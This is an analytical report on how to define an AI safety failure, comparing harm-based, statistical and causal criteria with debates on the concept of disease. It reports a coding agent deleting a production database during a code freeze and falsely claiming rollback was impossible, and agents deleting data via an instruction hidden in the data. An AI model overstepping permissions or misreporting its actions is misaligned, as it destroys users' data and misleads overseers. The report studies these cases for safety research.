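# How to define an AI safety failure: by harm, or by the interventions developers can make

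## What is being defined when an AI failure is called a safety failure?

In ordinary use, an AI safety failure occurs when an AI system goes wrong in a way that affects whether people can use it safely. Engineers, AI companies and regulators use the phrase to distinguish these failures from tasks the system was too weak to do, deliberate misuse, and mistakes by the people running it, but they disagree about which cases count. Philosophers of medicine have a similar dispute about what makes a condition a disease and what makes a disease genetic, and several of their answers also apply to AI.

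Ordinary incidents show the disagreement. In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, reported that a coding agent (a language model that writes code and runs commands on its own) from the company Replit had deleted his application's production database, which held its live data. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which he allowed no changes. The agent then wrongly reported that no rollback was possible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) recount the incident in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* and say that most discussion of such cases focuses on whether the model should have acted differently or what the software around it should have blocked. Observers will disagree about whether the problem was a model too weak for the job, a model that disregarded a plain instruction, or a platform that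 let an agent reach live data. Because the data was restored, it is also not obvious that anyone was harmed.

### Basic terms

Safety engineering has a definition of failure that doesn't mention harm. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, take it from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: a system fails when it does not or cannot perform its expected function, for a specified time and under specified conditions. A failure in this sense is an event, while an error is a state of the system, such as a bug, that may lead to one. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, points to a gap between what people intend when they put an AI system to work and the specifications that engineers build it from. Where that gap is wide, two competent observers can disagree about what function was expected, and so about whether the system failed.

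Harm means that a person or group ends up worse off than some stated baseline, and philosophers dispute which baseline to use. Habli notes that system safety traditionally put physical injury first, then property damage, while discussions of AI tend to add discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm but has not yet, such as Habli's example of a system that misreads a "slow down" traffic sign in fog. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Habli uses these concepts to define AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Because the definition concerns use in a particular place and among particular people, the same model can be safe in one service and unsafe in another.

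Three parties shape that use. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a service, and the user gives it tasks. One company can be both developer and deployer, for example when it trains a model and sells a coding agent that runs on it. The parties know different things. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 86 about building software on models trained by others, which makes them deployers as the term is used here. These practitioners generally knew what could go wrong, but often did too little about it when preparing a project and choosing a model. Habli adds that deployers of general-purpose AI often have no access to the model or its training data, which they would need to judge how likely harm is.

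The parties also differ in what they can change. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor, made to see or alter its effect on an outcome. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, for example, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) hold a set of tasks fixed and swap only the model, or only the software around it, to see which failures go away. An intervention is *available* when a named party can carry it out at a given time and at acceptable cost. Few parties besides its developer can retrain a large model, but a deployer can withdraw an agent's database password the same day.

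### Two questions

An event can be a failure without being a safety failure. It may instead be a capability failure, which happens because the system is unable to do the task; misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm; or operator error, in which the deployer or user makes a mistake, such as connecting an agent to the wrong database. Habli uses intent to separate safety failures from misuse, treating unintended harm as a safety matter and malicious harm as a security matter.

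Doctors face the same pair of questions when they ask whether a condition is a disease and whether a disease is genetic. Philosophers in this debate use "disease" broadly, to include injuries and disabilities, as *What We Argue about when We Argue about Disease* (2023) points out. In *A Disease by any other Name*, a paper on the concept of a genetic disease, Smith (2001) treats the two questions separately. Smith leaves open whether obesity is a disease, assuming in a note that it is for the sake of argument. Smith then argues that human obesity is not genetic, at least in the affluent West, because genes probably account for only a small fraction of cases and diet for far more. A reader who doesn't consider obesity a disease can still accept this conclusion about its causes.

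Writers on AI have been less careful. Gao and colleagues count unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour as an AI failure only if it results in "immediate technical harms", so a wrong output that a reviewer catches in time may not count as a failure of any kind. Scott and Yampolskiy instead include too much. Their list of failures includes Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre on social media. They grant that the software has exactly its intended effect, so it did not fail by Leveson's definition, which they had adopted a few pages earlier. They call it a failure because many western observers would consider the consequences harmful.

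Harm is also a poor guide to what kind of failure has occurred, since a system can be harmless only because it is incapable. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports tests of agents that operate phones. In scenarios where the right response was to refuse a harmful instruction, three of the agents took an unsafe action in 67 to 70 per cent of cases and achieved neither the safe nor the unsafe behaviour in another 28 to 30 per cent. In a different family of scenarios, one agent did not achieve either behaviour in any case. It did no damage there, but that is not evidence of caution. For a similar reason, *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark built from records of agents at work, labels the harm separately from the manner of failing, and recognises that a harm may come from an attacker, a user's honest mistake or the model.

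Sorting failures by kind usually means choosing one cause for each, though nearly every failure has several. Smith, following the philosopher Germund Hesslow, separates causal connection (finding out which factors are causes) from causal selection (picking one of them to cite as the explanation). When a barn burns down, people blame the match and leave out the oxygen, though the fire needed both. Knowing more about the causes does not remove the need to choose one. Smith imagines an alien physician who can trace a patient's cancer down to the subatomic level but, when asked what caused it, can only point to the whole causal diagram.

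According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), most philosophers who discuss causal selection, the choice of which contributing factor to call the cause, conclude that it is pragmatic in some sense but disagree about whether that makes it arbitrary. Kronfeldner (2014), in *How norms make causes*, thinks people treat oxygen as a background condition of a fire, not its cause, because they want the oxygen to stay as it is or do not care to change it. On that view, selection depends partly on what people are willing to intervene on.

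Kaya and colleagues tested six small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on tasks that contained hazards, across nine database engines. With the engines' default settings, protected rows were permanently lost in 0 to 15 per cent of trials depending on the engine, and in 3.0 to 16.8 per cent depending on the model. The researchers caution that choices in their test software affected some of the engine figures. Even taken at face value, the two ranges show only that both the model and the engine matter, not that either one is *the* cause.

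### Four criteria

Four criteria compete to answer one or other of these questions:

- The *harm criterion*: a failure is a safety failure if it causes harm or creates a risk of it.
- The *statistical criterion*: a condition is a failure, or a disease, if it falls far enough below what is typical in a reference class, meaning the group against which one compares the individual or system.
- The *epidemiological criterion*: the main cause of a condition is the factor that explains who has it and who does not in a given population.
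- The *manipulability criterion*: a failure or disease belongs to the kind whose interventions would prevent or remove it.

No published work appears to compare these four for AI. This report reconstructs the AI wording for harm from safety engineering, and for the other three from the philosophy of medicine.

The statistical criterion is best suited to deciding whether something counts as a failure, or as a disease, at all. It compares performance with a norm without regard to causes, so it cannot distinguish a safety failure from an equally rare capability failure.

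The harm criterion, as worded here, applies to something already judged a failure and helps determine what kind of failure it is. It distinguishes a deleted database from a misspelt comment in the code. It is less useful for distinguishing safety failures from misuse or operators' errors, because those also cause harm.

The epidemiological and manipulability criteria also address what kind of failure something is, by looking at causes. Smith defends an epidemiological account, on which a disease is genetic in a given population if the gene causes most cases of the disease and makes most of its carriers ill. In the same paper, Smith considers a rival manipulability criterion, on which a disease is genetic if and only if manipulating the genes is the best way to control it, but rejects it as too vague about "best". Applied to AI, the manipulability criterion counts a failure as a safety failure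 when the developer's interventions would prevent it. Neither criterion can establish that something is a failure, since a developer could also train a model to stop using semicolons, even though using them isn't a failure.

Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme comes close to combining two of the four. They grade each incident for its consequences and, separately, for how preventable it was, from "trivially preventable" to "unpreventable". They rate the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients overdoses, as causing physical harm to individuals and as "preventable with some difficulty". Their preventability scale measures how hard prevention would be, but doesn't specify who would have to do it.

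### What depends on the label

The label affects who must act. People who class a deletion as a safety failure of the model will look to the developer for a fix, while those who class it as an operator's error will look to whoever set the permissions. Zhao (2026) makes a related point in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same") about Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both safety and security. Zhao argues that a mistake in terms can lead to mistakes in risk registers, in assignments of responsibility and in the evidence reviewers request. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car claim to have a remedy for every hazard they have identified, but an attacker could bypass the signature check and install altered software. A reviewer who thinks of this only as an *anquan* problem may recheck the list of hazards and never ask for an analysis of attackers.

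What counts as a failure also determines what gets reported. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off the step where a person approves each command. Two of their agents then deleted tables in production systems. The developers had recently made both tables for temporary use and meant to rebuild them, so the organisation judged the deletions authorised and harmless, and its criteria did not class them as security incidents. The account is anonymised and includes no claim about how common such events are. Still, the agents could have deleted things that mattered, with nobody in a position to stop them, and an incident log kept by those criteria would not show this.

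Release decisions raise the same issue. A developer that holds a model back for safety failures, but ships it with known capability failures, has to classify each bad test result as one or the other before it can apply the rule. The rule would allow the release of a phone agent that is harmless only because it cannot work the phone, and the next version might be able to.

In medicine, Smith observes that a disease's research funding and social acceptability depend on its causal classification. Kukla (2022) argues in *What Counts as a Disease, and Why Does It Matter?* that a single definition of disease is hopeless because the concept serves such different purposes for different stakeholders. The same may well be true of "safety failure" for developers, deployers and regulators.

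### An invented case: the deleted database

In one task, Kaya and colleagues asked their agents to clean up "staging", the copy of a system that engineers use for testing, because it had filled with old test data. Across all tasks on one database engine, Valkey, 57 trials ended in loss of protected data. In 23 of those, the agent emptied production with a wipe command intended for staging. The layout contributed to this, because production data sat in the database where every connection starts.

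This example and its numbers are invented. A user tells a coding agent to tidy the test data in a project. In 40 of 10,000 runs, the agent deletes the live database. Backups prevent any loss in 30 of those runs but not in the other 10. Comparable agents delete the live database in 35 to 45 of 10,000 runs on the same task.

The developer, the user and the deployer can each change something:

| Change | Who makes it | Deletions in 10,000 runs |
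|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 |
| More training | Developer | 8 |
| Clearer instructions | User | 25 |
| Removal of deletion rights | Deployer | 0 |

Each figure assumes that only that change is made. Results in practice are usually less clear-cut than the zero. When Kaya and colleagues restricted their agents' accounts in line with the vendors' guidance, the loss of original rows stopped on two engines but stayed almost the same on four others, partly because the restricted accounts still allowed deletions prompted by an instruction hidden in the data.

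## Can harm decide what counts as a safety failure?

In the invented case of the deleted database, an agent permanently destroyed data in 10 of 10,000 runs, and in another 30 it deleted data that backups restored. The harm criterion clearly covers the 10. Whether it covers the 30 depends on how broadly one reads the words "or creates a risk of it". Whether it also covers effects other than lost data, such as a user's distress, depends on what people agree to call harm.

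### Which harms count

The oldest version of the harm criterion comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that spread through the nuclear, aviation and similar industries between the 1950s and the 1980s. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of system safety as reducing the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. Engineers focused on physical harm because almost everyone agrees that it is bad, investigators can usually observe and measure it, and the machines of the time could do little other damage. No useful machine is free of risk, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) notes that the answer varies with the industry and the application.

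Fearnley, Cairns and their co-authors want safety assessments to cover psychological harm, which they define loosely as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They cite a case in which Google's Gemini responded to a true-or-false question about American households by telling the user to die. Their definition includes frustration, but a system that only frustrates people can still count as safe, because the risk may be acceptable. They cite Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as physical or psychological, as a precedent.

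Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harm, meaning damage to whole communities or institutions, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. They would leave it to the wider field of "ethical AI". Systemic harm builds up slowly and depends on politics and economics as well as on the AI system. Testers cannot detect it from a model's outputs, so existing methods of risk assessment are poorly suited to it. But that is a limitation of the assessors' tools, not a reason to discount the harm. The exclusion is also hard to maintain. The same paper mentions automated systems that falsely accused people of being in debt, and supposes that those people suffered psychologically. Much systemic harm causes individual distress of this kind, which would bring it back into the assessment.

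Fearnley and Habli trace how the boundary of "safety" has moved, without saying where it should be. They borrow the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of *concept creep*, the tendency of harm-related concepts to widen over time to new kinds of case and to milder ones. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children against someone weaker, and now covers adults at work and single, unintended acts. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has likewise widened to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, including effects on users' moods and general wellbeing. They attribute some of the disputes within AI safety to this widening and don't say whether it is progress. But they expect it to improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, because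 developers will have to specify which harms they mean. The widening is awkward for a definition of safety failure based on harm, because an old incident can become a safety failure as the list of harms grows, even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. All harms qualify, from biased decisions to mass death. The definition is of a research field, but applied to failures it becomes the harm criterion with no restriction on which harms count. They argue that a boundary based on severity would hide common causes. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is the contents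 of its training text. They also argue that a field will prevent more harm if it ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent than if it excludes some projects in advance.

Others want to reserve the word "safety" for preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and others that describes "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced systems will threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade. He wants one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI lend fairly, because the problems are different. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, asked only that people be precise and talk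 about deepfakes if deepfakes are what worry them. Albergotti compares the broad view to making America's workplace safety regulator responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that early work on safe algorithms always used a broad definition and that Britain's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow it.

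Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A broad field would still put work on catastrophe first if that work prevented the most harm, but it wouldn't do so automatically. Their argument is weak where it assumes that a broad field would rank projects on their merits. A broad name doesn't make funders do that, and a narrow field can exist alongside others, roughly as Yudkowsky proposed.

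The narrow view is a poor way to sort failures, though. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, cites a definition of catastrophic harm that involves "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". The damage from the deleted database falls far below that. If the same agent made the same mistake in a bank's payment system, the damage might come near it, and the mistake would then count as a different kind of failure because of where the deployer had connected the agent. Severity is worth recording, but separately from the kind of failure.

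### Harm compared with what?

People who agree on the list of harms can still disagree about whether one has occurred, because harm is a comparison. On the most widely accepted account in philosophy, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They use a causal model, a set of variables with equations that fix each variable's value from its causes, to work out what would have happened had someone acted differently. Where only a few outcomes are possible, and in slightly simpler notation than theirs, the harm is

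$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y'}P(Y_d=y'\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{U(d,x,y')-U(a,x,y),\;0\}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $a$ is the action that someone took, and $d$ is the default action, which serves as the baseline.
- $x$ is the context, meaning circumstances that the action cannot affect, such as whether the backups work.
- $y$ is the outcome that occurred, and $y'$ is an outcome that might have occurred under the default action.
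- $P(Y_d=y'\mid a,x,y)$ is the probability, worked out from the causal model and given everything that did happen, that the default action would have led to $y'$.
- $U$ is utility, a number for how good the result is for the user.
- $\max\{\dots,0\}$ keeps only the alternatives in which the user would have been better off, so that gains in some of them cannot cancel losses in others.

In the database example, the action is running the agent on the task, and the utilities are invented. The result is worth 10 if the agent tidies the test data and leaves the live data alone, 9 if the live data is safe but the test data still needs tidying, and 0 if the live data is gone. If the backups restore everything, the result is worth 9, ignoring the interruption.

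In one of the 10 worst runs, the actual utility is 0. If the baseline is leaving the project alone, the user would certainly have ended up with 9, so the sum has a single term, 1 × (9 − 0), and the harm is 9. If the baseline is doing the task properly, the harm is 10. In a run with restored data, the harm is 9 − 9 = 0 against the first baseline and 10 − 9 = 1 against the second, so whether the user was harmed at all depends on the baseline.

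*Expected* harm is the average of $h$ over an action's possible outcomes, and one can calculate it before anyone acts. If the baseline is leaving the project alone, expected harm is (10 × 9) / 10,000, or 0.009 per run. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and its default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Here the expected benefit is 0.996, because the agent raises the user's utility from 9 to 10 in 9,960 of the 10,000 runs. The agent is well worth using on average, even though ten users lost their data.

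The answer is less definite if the baseline is what another agent would have done. Suppose a rival agent has the same record of 9,960 successes, 30 restorations and 10 losses. If some projects contain a trap that catches both agents, the rival would have done no better in any run, so the harm is zero. If the two agents fail in different runs, the rival would have succeeded in every run that the first agent failed.

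| Baseline | Harm in a run with permanent loss | Harm in a run with restored data | Expected harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project left alone | 9 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Task done properly | 10 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Rival agent, failing in the same runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival agent, failing in different runs | 10 | 1 | 0.013 |

The two agents' overall success rates cannot show which of the last two rows applies. Richens and colleagues make a similar point with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. A strong drug cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either drug, 80 per cent of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, however, the expected harm is zero for the mild drug and 0.1 for the strong one, because half of the people the strong drug kills would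 have survived untreated.

The formula doesn't specify a baseline. Richens and colleagues accept this because they think asking whether a treatment was harmful, without naming a comparison, is as ambiguous as asking whether it was effective. The context often makes the baseline clear. If a doctor withholds a treatment that the guidelines require, the natural comparison is giving the treatment, but if a passer-by doesn't provide it, the natural comparison is no treatment.

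In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being for judging the outcome. On their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level instead of a better one. They object that on Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor who takes the default action can never cause harm, even when the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues would change the baseline in such a case to no treatment. Beckers and colleagues also have no general rule for choosing their default utility, but they regard this as a strength because it makes the disagreement explicit.

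The definitions also differ over duplicate threats. Suppose a faulty script would have wiped the database a minute after the agent did. If the baseline is leaving the project alone, the formula gives zero harm, because the data would have been lost anyway. Beckers and colleagues discuss a man who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, and conclude that the heart attack did harm him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with an extended formula that leaves out the action's effect on the other threat. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose which effects to leave out.

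When we judge an AI's harm against a baseline, the choice of baseline can reintroduce the rival criteria. Comparing the AI with similar agents measures it against a statistical norm, while comparing it with how it would have acted after more training measures what its developer could have prevented. Two people who both claim to go by harm may therefore disagree over the baseline, for reasons that have little to do with harm.

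### Four hard cases

In 30 of the 40 deletions, the backups worked and nobody was hurt, though the agent had done the same thing as in the other 10. The natural fix is to count risk as well as actual harm, as safety engineers ordinarily do when they start from hazards. But risk belongs to a system in use, whereas a failure is a single event. Every run of the agent carries an expected harm of 0.009, including the 9,960 runs in which nothing goes wrong. If that level is unacceptable, the system is unsafe, but the figure doesn't identify which runs failed. If it is acceptable, then on a strict reading even the 10 permanent losses aren't safety failures.

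The bow-tie diagram, which Fearnley, Cairns and their co-authors describe, avoids this problem. It has an undesired event in the centre, its causes and the preventive controls on the left, and its consequences and the controls that limit them on the right. The deletion would go in the centre and the backups on the right, so the deletion counts as a failure whether or not the backups work. However, somebody has to list the undesired events and show that each tends to lead to harm. *ATBench* has such a list for agents, with unsafe tool use and departures from procedure under one heading and misleading or unauthorised text under another. A short list will miss failures that nobody foresaw, but extending it far enough to catch them would make nearly every error count as a failure.

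A system can harm someone while working as specified. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The manufacturer's standard gives the driver ten seconds to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting the driver, Bob, and injures him. The collision would have injured him more severely. If the only alternative was to do nothing, Beckers and colleagues say the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, since the alternative was worse. Bob claims he could have swerved clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes an alert among the car's options, the car strictly harmed him. In both versions the car followed its specification, so by Leveson's definition there was no failure for the harm criterion to classify.

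The best repair is to measure failure against what the designers intended as well as what they specified. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks to civilisation, uses "accidental" for any unintended harm, including harm from a system that carries out its task effectively. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, defines a failure mode as the specific way a system departs from its intended function. It codes harms and failure modes separately, and when both appear in an incident, it treats them as associated without inferring that one caused the other. However, intentions are vaguer than specifications, and since hardly any designer intends an injury, every injury may come to look like a failure.

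Suppose a criminal asks a model to help make a poison, and it does. Judged by harm alone, this belongs in the same class as the deleted database. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would accept that, since preventing misuse also prevents harm, but it is little help to a company deciding whether to retrain a model or ban a customer. Habli separates the cases by intent, treating malicious harm as a matter of security. This works less well when the model is also at fault. Developers train models to refuse such requests, so a model that complies has failed at something, whoever asked. Intent is also hard to place when an attacker hides an instruction in data that an honest user's agent reads.

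A better approach is to settle first whether the system was supposed to refuse the request. If it was, complying is a failure, and the resulting harm makes it a safety failure as well as misuse. Otherwise, the case is only misuse. The drawback is that a developer who promises less will fail less often, unless a regulator or some other outsider decides what the system should refuse.

Beckers and colleagues also describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall, but sometimes misses an operable tumour. A patient whose tumour it misses dies without surgery. The patient's family argues that the outcome should be compared with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan, since a doctor would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system is the best available policy, and that the outcome should be compared only with others possible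 under that policy. The miss is a safety failure by the family's comparison, even if the system was unable to detect the tumour.

One could repair the criterion by excluding failures that the system was unable to avoid. That would keep safety failures and capability failures apart, but establishing what a system was able to do takes controlled experiments. An engineer would also find the result perverse, because brakes too weak to stop a lorry are clearly a safety failure. It seems better to let the categories overlap, so that one event can be both. However, if a developer's release rule treats the two kinds differently, two conflicting requirements will then apply to the missed tumour.

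### Can outcomes show that a system was misaligned?

Two of these repairs rely on what people intended, and Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that people too easily reconstruct intentions from results. He argues that nobody can infer *misalignment*, a departure of a system's behaviour or objectives from what humans intend, from outcomes alone. An aligned system may do harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Nobody can observe intentions directly either, and "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or a result the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the relevant intention independently of the outcome, almost any bad result can later be called unintended, and misalignment becomes an unfalsifiable explanation for every failure.

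Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time and not simply by how it turned out. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system was arguably aligned, given the intentions and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later contribute to severe harm to society, a test based on consequences could classify the system as misaligned in retrospect. The test also doesn't specify how long to wait before the judgment is final.

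This is a good argument against treating a harmful outcome as proof of a defect in the model. It is weaker against the harm criterion, which can be applied without any claim about what the model was aiming at. Losing somebody's records matters for safety even if the agent had exactly the objectives its developer intended. The argument is stronger against measuring failure by the designers' intentions, unless they wrote them down before anyone used the system.

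Definitions based on risk mostly avoid letting luck decide what counts as a failure. They rely on an estimate of expected harm, made before the action from what people know then, which is the kind of judgement Großmann recommends. One lucky or unlucky result doesn't change what it was reasonable to expect. A long run of losses may show that the estimate was wrong, but this is a legitimate use of outcomes, because they are evidence of how often the system fails.

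Defining a safety failure by the risk of harm still has problems, as another of Großmann's examples suggests. An AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which looks harmless. But a pathogen that nobody knows about, and that relies on a closely related interaction, already exists in the wild. If risk means the chance of harm given all the facts, the help was dangerous from the start, and its classification will change when someone discovers the pathogen. If risk means the chance of harm given what people knew, the classification is stable, but a developer benefits from never having looked for dangers.

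Negligence law suggests a middle option, because its standard is what was knowable, which includes more than what anyone actually knew. By that standard, a failure would count as a safety failure if a reasonable investigation at the time would have shown that failures of its type carried an unacceptable risk of harm. Someone must still decide how far ahead to count the harms. A few months would probably be enough for a deleted database, but it is hard to see what would justify any particular cut-off for an invention like the Transformer.

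## Can departure from a statistical norm decide it, as in one theory of disease?

A definition that relied only on facts would avoid disputes over which harms count and what to compare them with. Boorse's *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977) proposed one for disease, the *biostatistical theory*. He argued that natural science can establish whether a condition is a disease, regardless of whether anyone dislikes it or can treat it. He told the Australian newspaper The Medical Republic in an email that he had wanted an objective basis for criticising political abuses of psychiatry, such as Soviet doctors' diagnosis of dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia".

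### Boorse's definition

Boorse wants to explain the medical idea that health is the absence of disease, which requires the broad sense of "disease" that includes injuries. His definition has four steps:

1. *Reference class.* Compare an organism with others of the same functional design. For people, this means others of the same sex and age group.
2. *Normal function.* Find out what each part typically contributes to the survival and reproduction of the class's members. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping keeps people alive and the sound of the heartbeat does not.
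3. *Health.* An organism is healthy if every part is ready to perform all its normal functions, when the usual occasions arise, with at least typical efficiency.
4. *Disease.* A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

On this theory, a part that cannot perform its function has a *dysfunction*, and every dysfunction is a disease. Rarity alone is not enough, because only unusually low efficiency counts. Red hair and the heart of a long-distance runner are unusual but healthy. An overactive thyroid is still diseased, since its function is to release the right amount of hormone, and too much serves the body as badly as too little. A part that lacks the ability to perform its function is dysfunctional even if that ability is never needed, so a haemophiliac whom others protect from every injury still has a disease.

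In this theory, Boorse looks at parts of the body because the performance of the whole can mislead. He describes two men who cannot lift a heavy weight. One has ordinary muscles, while the other is a strong man weakened by Addison's disease, a disorder of the adrenal glands. Since they perform equally badly, a doctor can tell them apart only by examining the glands.

"Typical efficiency" needs a cut-off. Boorse counts a part as normal if its efficiency lies within or above "some chosen central region" of the population's distribution. He accepts that the choice is a convention, but thinks it rarely matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

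### Who is ill depends on the class and the cut-off

An invented example shows how much can depend on these choices. Doctors measure the efficiency of an organ in 10,000 people aged 30 and 10,000 aged 70. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, with an average of 100 points in the younger group and 80 in the older. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is 15 in both.

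The doctors could compare each person with others of the same age or with everyone. The average for everyone is 90, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15^2+10^2}$, or about 18, because each group's average is 10 points from 90. They could also set the cut-off at either 2 or 1.5 standard deviations below the average.

| Reference class | Cut-off | Lowest healthy score | Diseased at 30 | Diseased at 70 |
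|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same age | 2 | 70 at age 30, 50 at age 70 | 228 | 228 |
| Same age | 1.5 | 77.5 at age 30, 57.5 at age 70 | 668 | 668 |
| Everyone | 2 | 54 | 11 | 412 |
| Everyone | 1.5 | 63 | 68 | 1,280 |

Each person's organs are the same in every row. A 30-year-old who scores 65 counts as diseased when compared with other 30-year-olds and healthy when compared with everyone. Under the same-age comparison, moving the cut-off from 2 to 1.5 standard deviations nearly triples the number of patients in each group. At either cut-off, that comparison also classes the same share of people as diseased however well or badly the group is doing. If every 70-year-old lost 20 points, their average and cut-off score would also fall by 20, and 228 of them would still count as diseased.

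Boorse needs reference classes because what is normal in one group can be a disease in another. A testosterone level that is normal in a man, for example, can be a disease in a woman. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asks why Boorse may define these classes by age and sex but not by, say, heavy drinking. A heavy drinker with a damaged liver is normal compared with other heavy drinkers, and would therefore count as healthy. Boorse can't exclude that class on the ground that its members have diseased livers, because his theory is supposed to determine which livers are diseased. He requires a "natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", but Kingma finds no reading of this phrase that admits only the classes he wants. People with Down's syndrome, for example, also occur in nature, resemble one another and share a genetic cause, so these criteria would not exclude them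 as a class.

Kingma imagines a rival theory identical to Boorse's except that it also sorts people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, though Boorse denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. On the rival theory, homosexuality is healthy because it is normal among homosexual people. No empirical fact shows which theory sorts people into the right classes.

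Kingma expects Boorse to reply that choosing between concepts is a matter of values, but that the chosen concept need not be evaluative, just as a builder's preference for wood doesn't make "wood" an evaluative word. She accepts this, but it leaves the theory unable to settle a contested case. The facts determine who is diseased only after someone has chosen the reference classes, and that choice may already have decided the case.

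The choice of where to draw the line also changes how many people count as ill. Doctors diagnose polycystic ovary syndrome from three things: levels of androgens (hormones such as testosterone), the regularity of ovulation, and cysts in the ovaries. The Rotterdam criteria and those of America's National Institutes of Health combine these differently. According to The Medical Republic, the first identify 18 per cent of women as having the condition and the second 9 per cent. The newspaper also reports that a change of definition in 2008 raised the share of American women over 65 classed as having osteoporosis from 21 per cent to 72 per cent. *Current Dilemmas in Defining the Boundaries of Disease* (2017), by the epidemiologist Jenny Doust and her colleagues, uses the polycystic ovary example to argue that Boorse's theory gives too little guidance on where to draw the line, and that no value-free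 method exists.

Boorse replied that whether a condition is pathological is a scientific question, but that medicine has no answer to how serious it must be before people call it a disease. He counts every pathological condition as a disease, whether mild or severe. That protects the theory, but it does not help a doctor choose between the two sets of criteria. A new name does not settle the matter either. In *What's in a name?*, Dalamaga (2026) reports that an international consensus process has renamed the condition polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, because the old name drew attention to the ovaries and away from its wider effects on hormones and metabolism. Dalamaga says that one in eight women have it, which falls between the other two figures.

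*The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease* (Schramme, 2021) proposes setting the cut-off by what the rest of the body needs. A heart pumps enough if the systems that depend on it can do their work, which takes about five litres a minute in a resting adult. Statistics help researchers find that level but do not define it, so a deficit can be a dysfunction even if it is common. Schramme concedes that somebody must still choose a baseline, such as resting or running, though he thinks the facts settle everything else. His threshold is less arbitrary than a number of standard deviations, but it is based on what the body needs instead of a statistical norm.

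### Must a dysfunction do harm?

A different objection is that the theory counts too much as disease. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, agrees with Boorse that every disorder involves a dysfunction and that biologists can identify dysfunctions without judging them good or bad. Unlike Boorse, he defines a part's function as what natural selection designed it to do, whatever it typically contributes now (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Concepts of Disease and Health*). He also requires that a dysfunction harm the individual who has it before it counts as a disorder, and whether something is harmful is a value judgement.

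He offers four kinds of case in which, he says, doctors recognise a dysfunction but not a disorder:

- people who carry an infection without becoming ill;
- people who are HIV-positive;
- benign mutations;
- *situs inversus totalis*, in which a person's internal organs form a mirror image of the usual arrangement.

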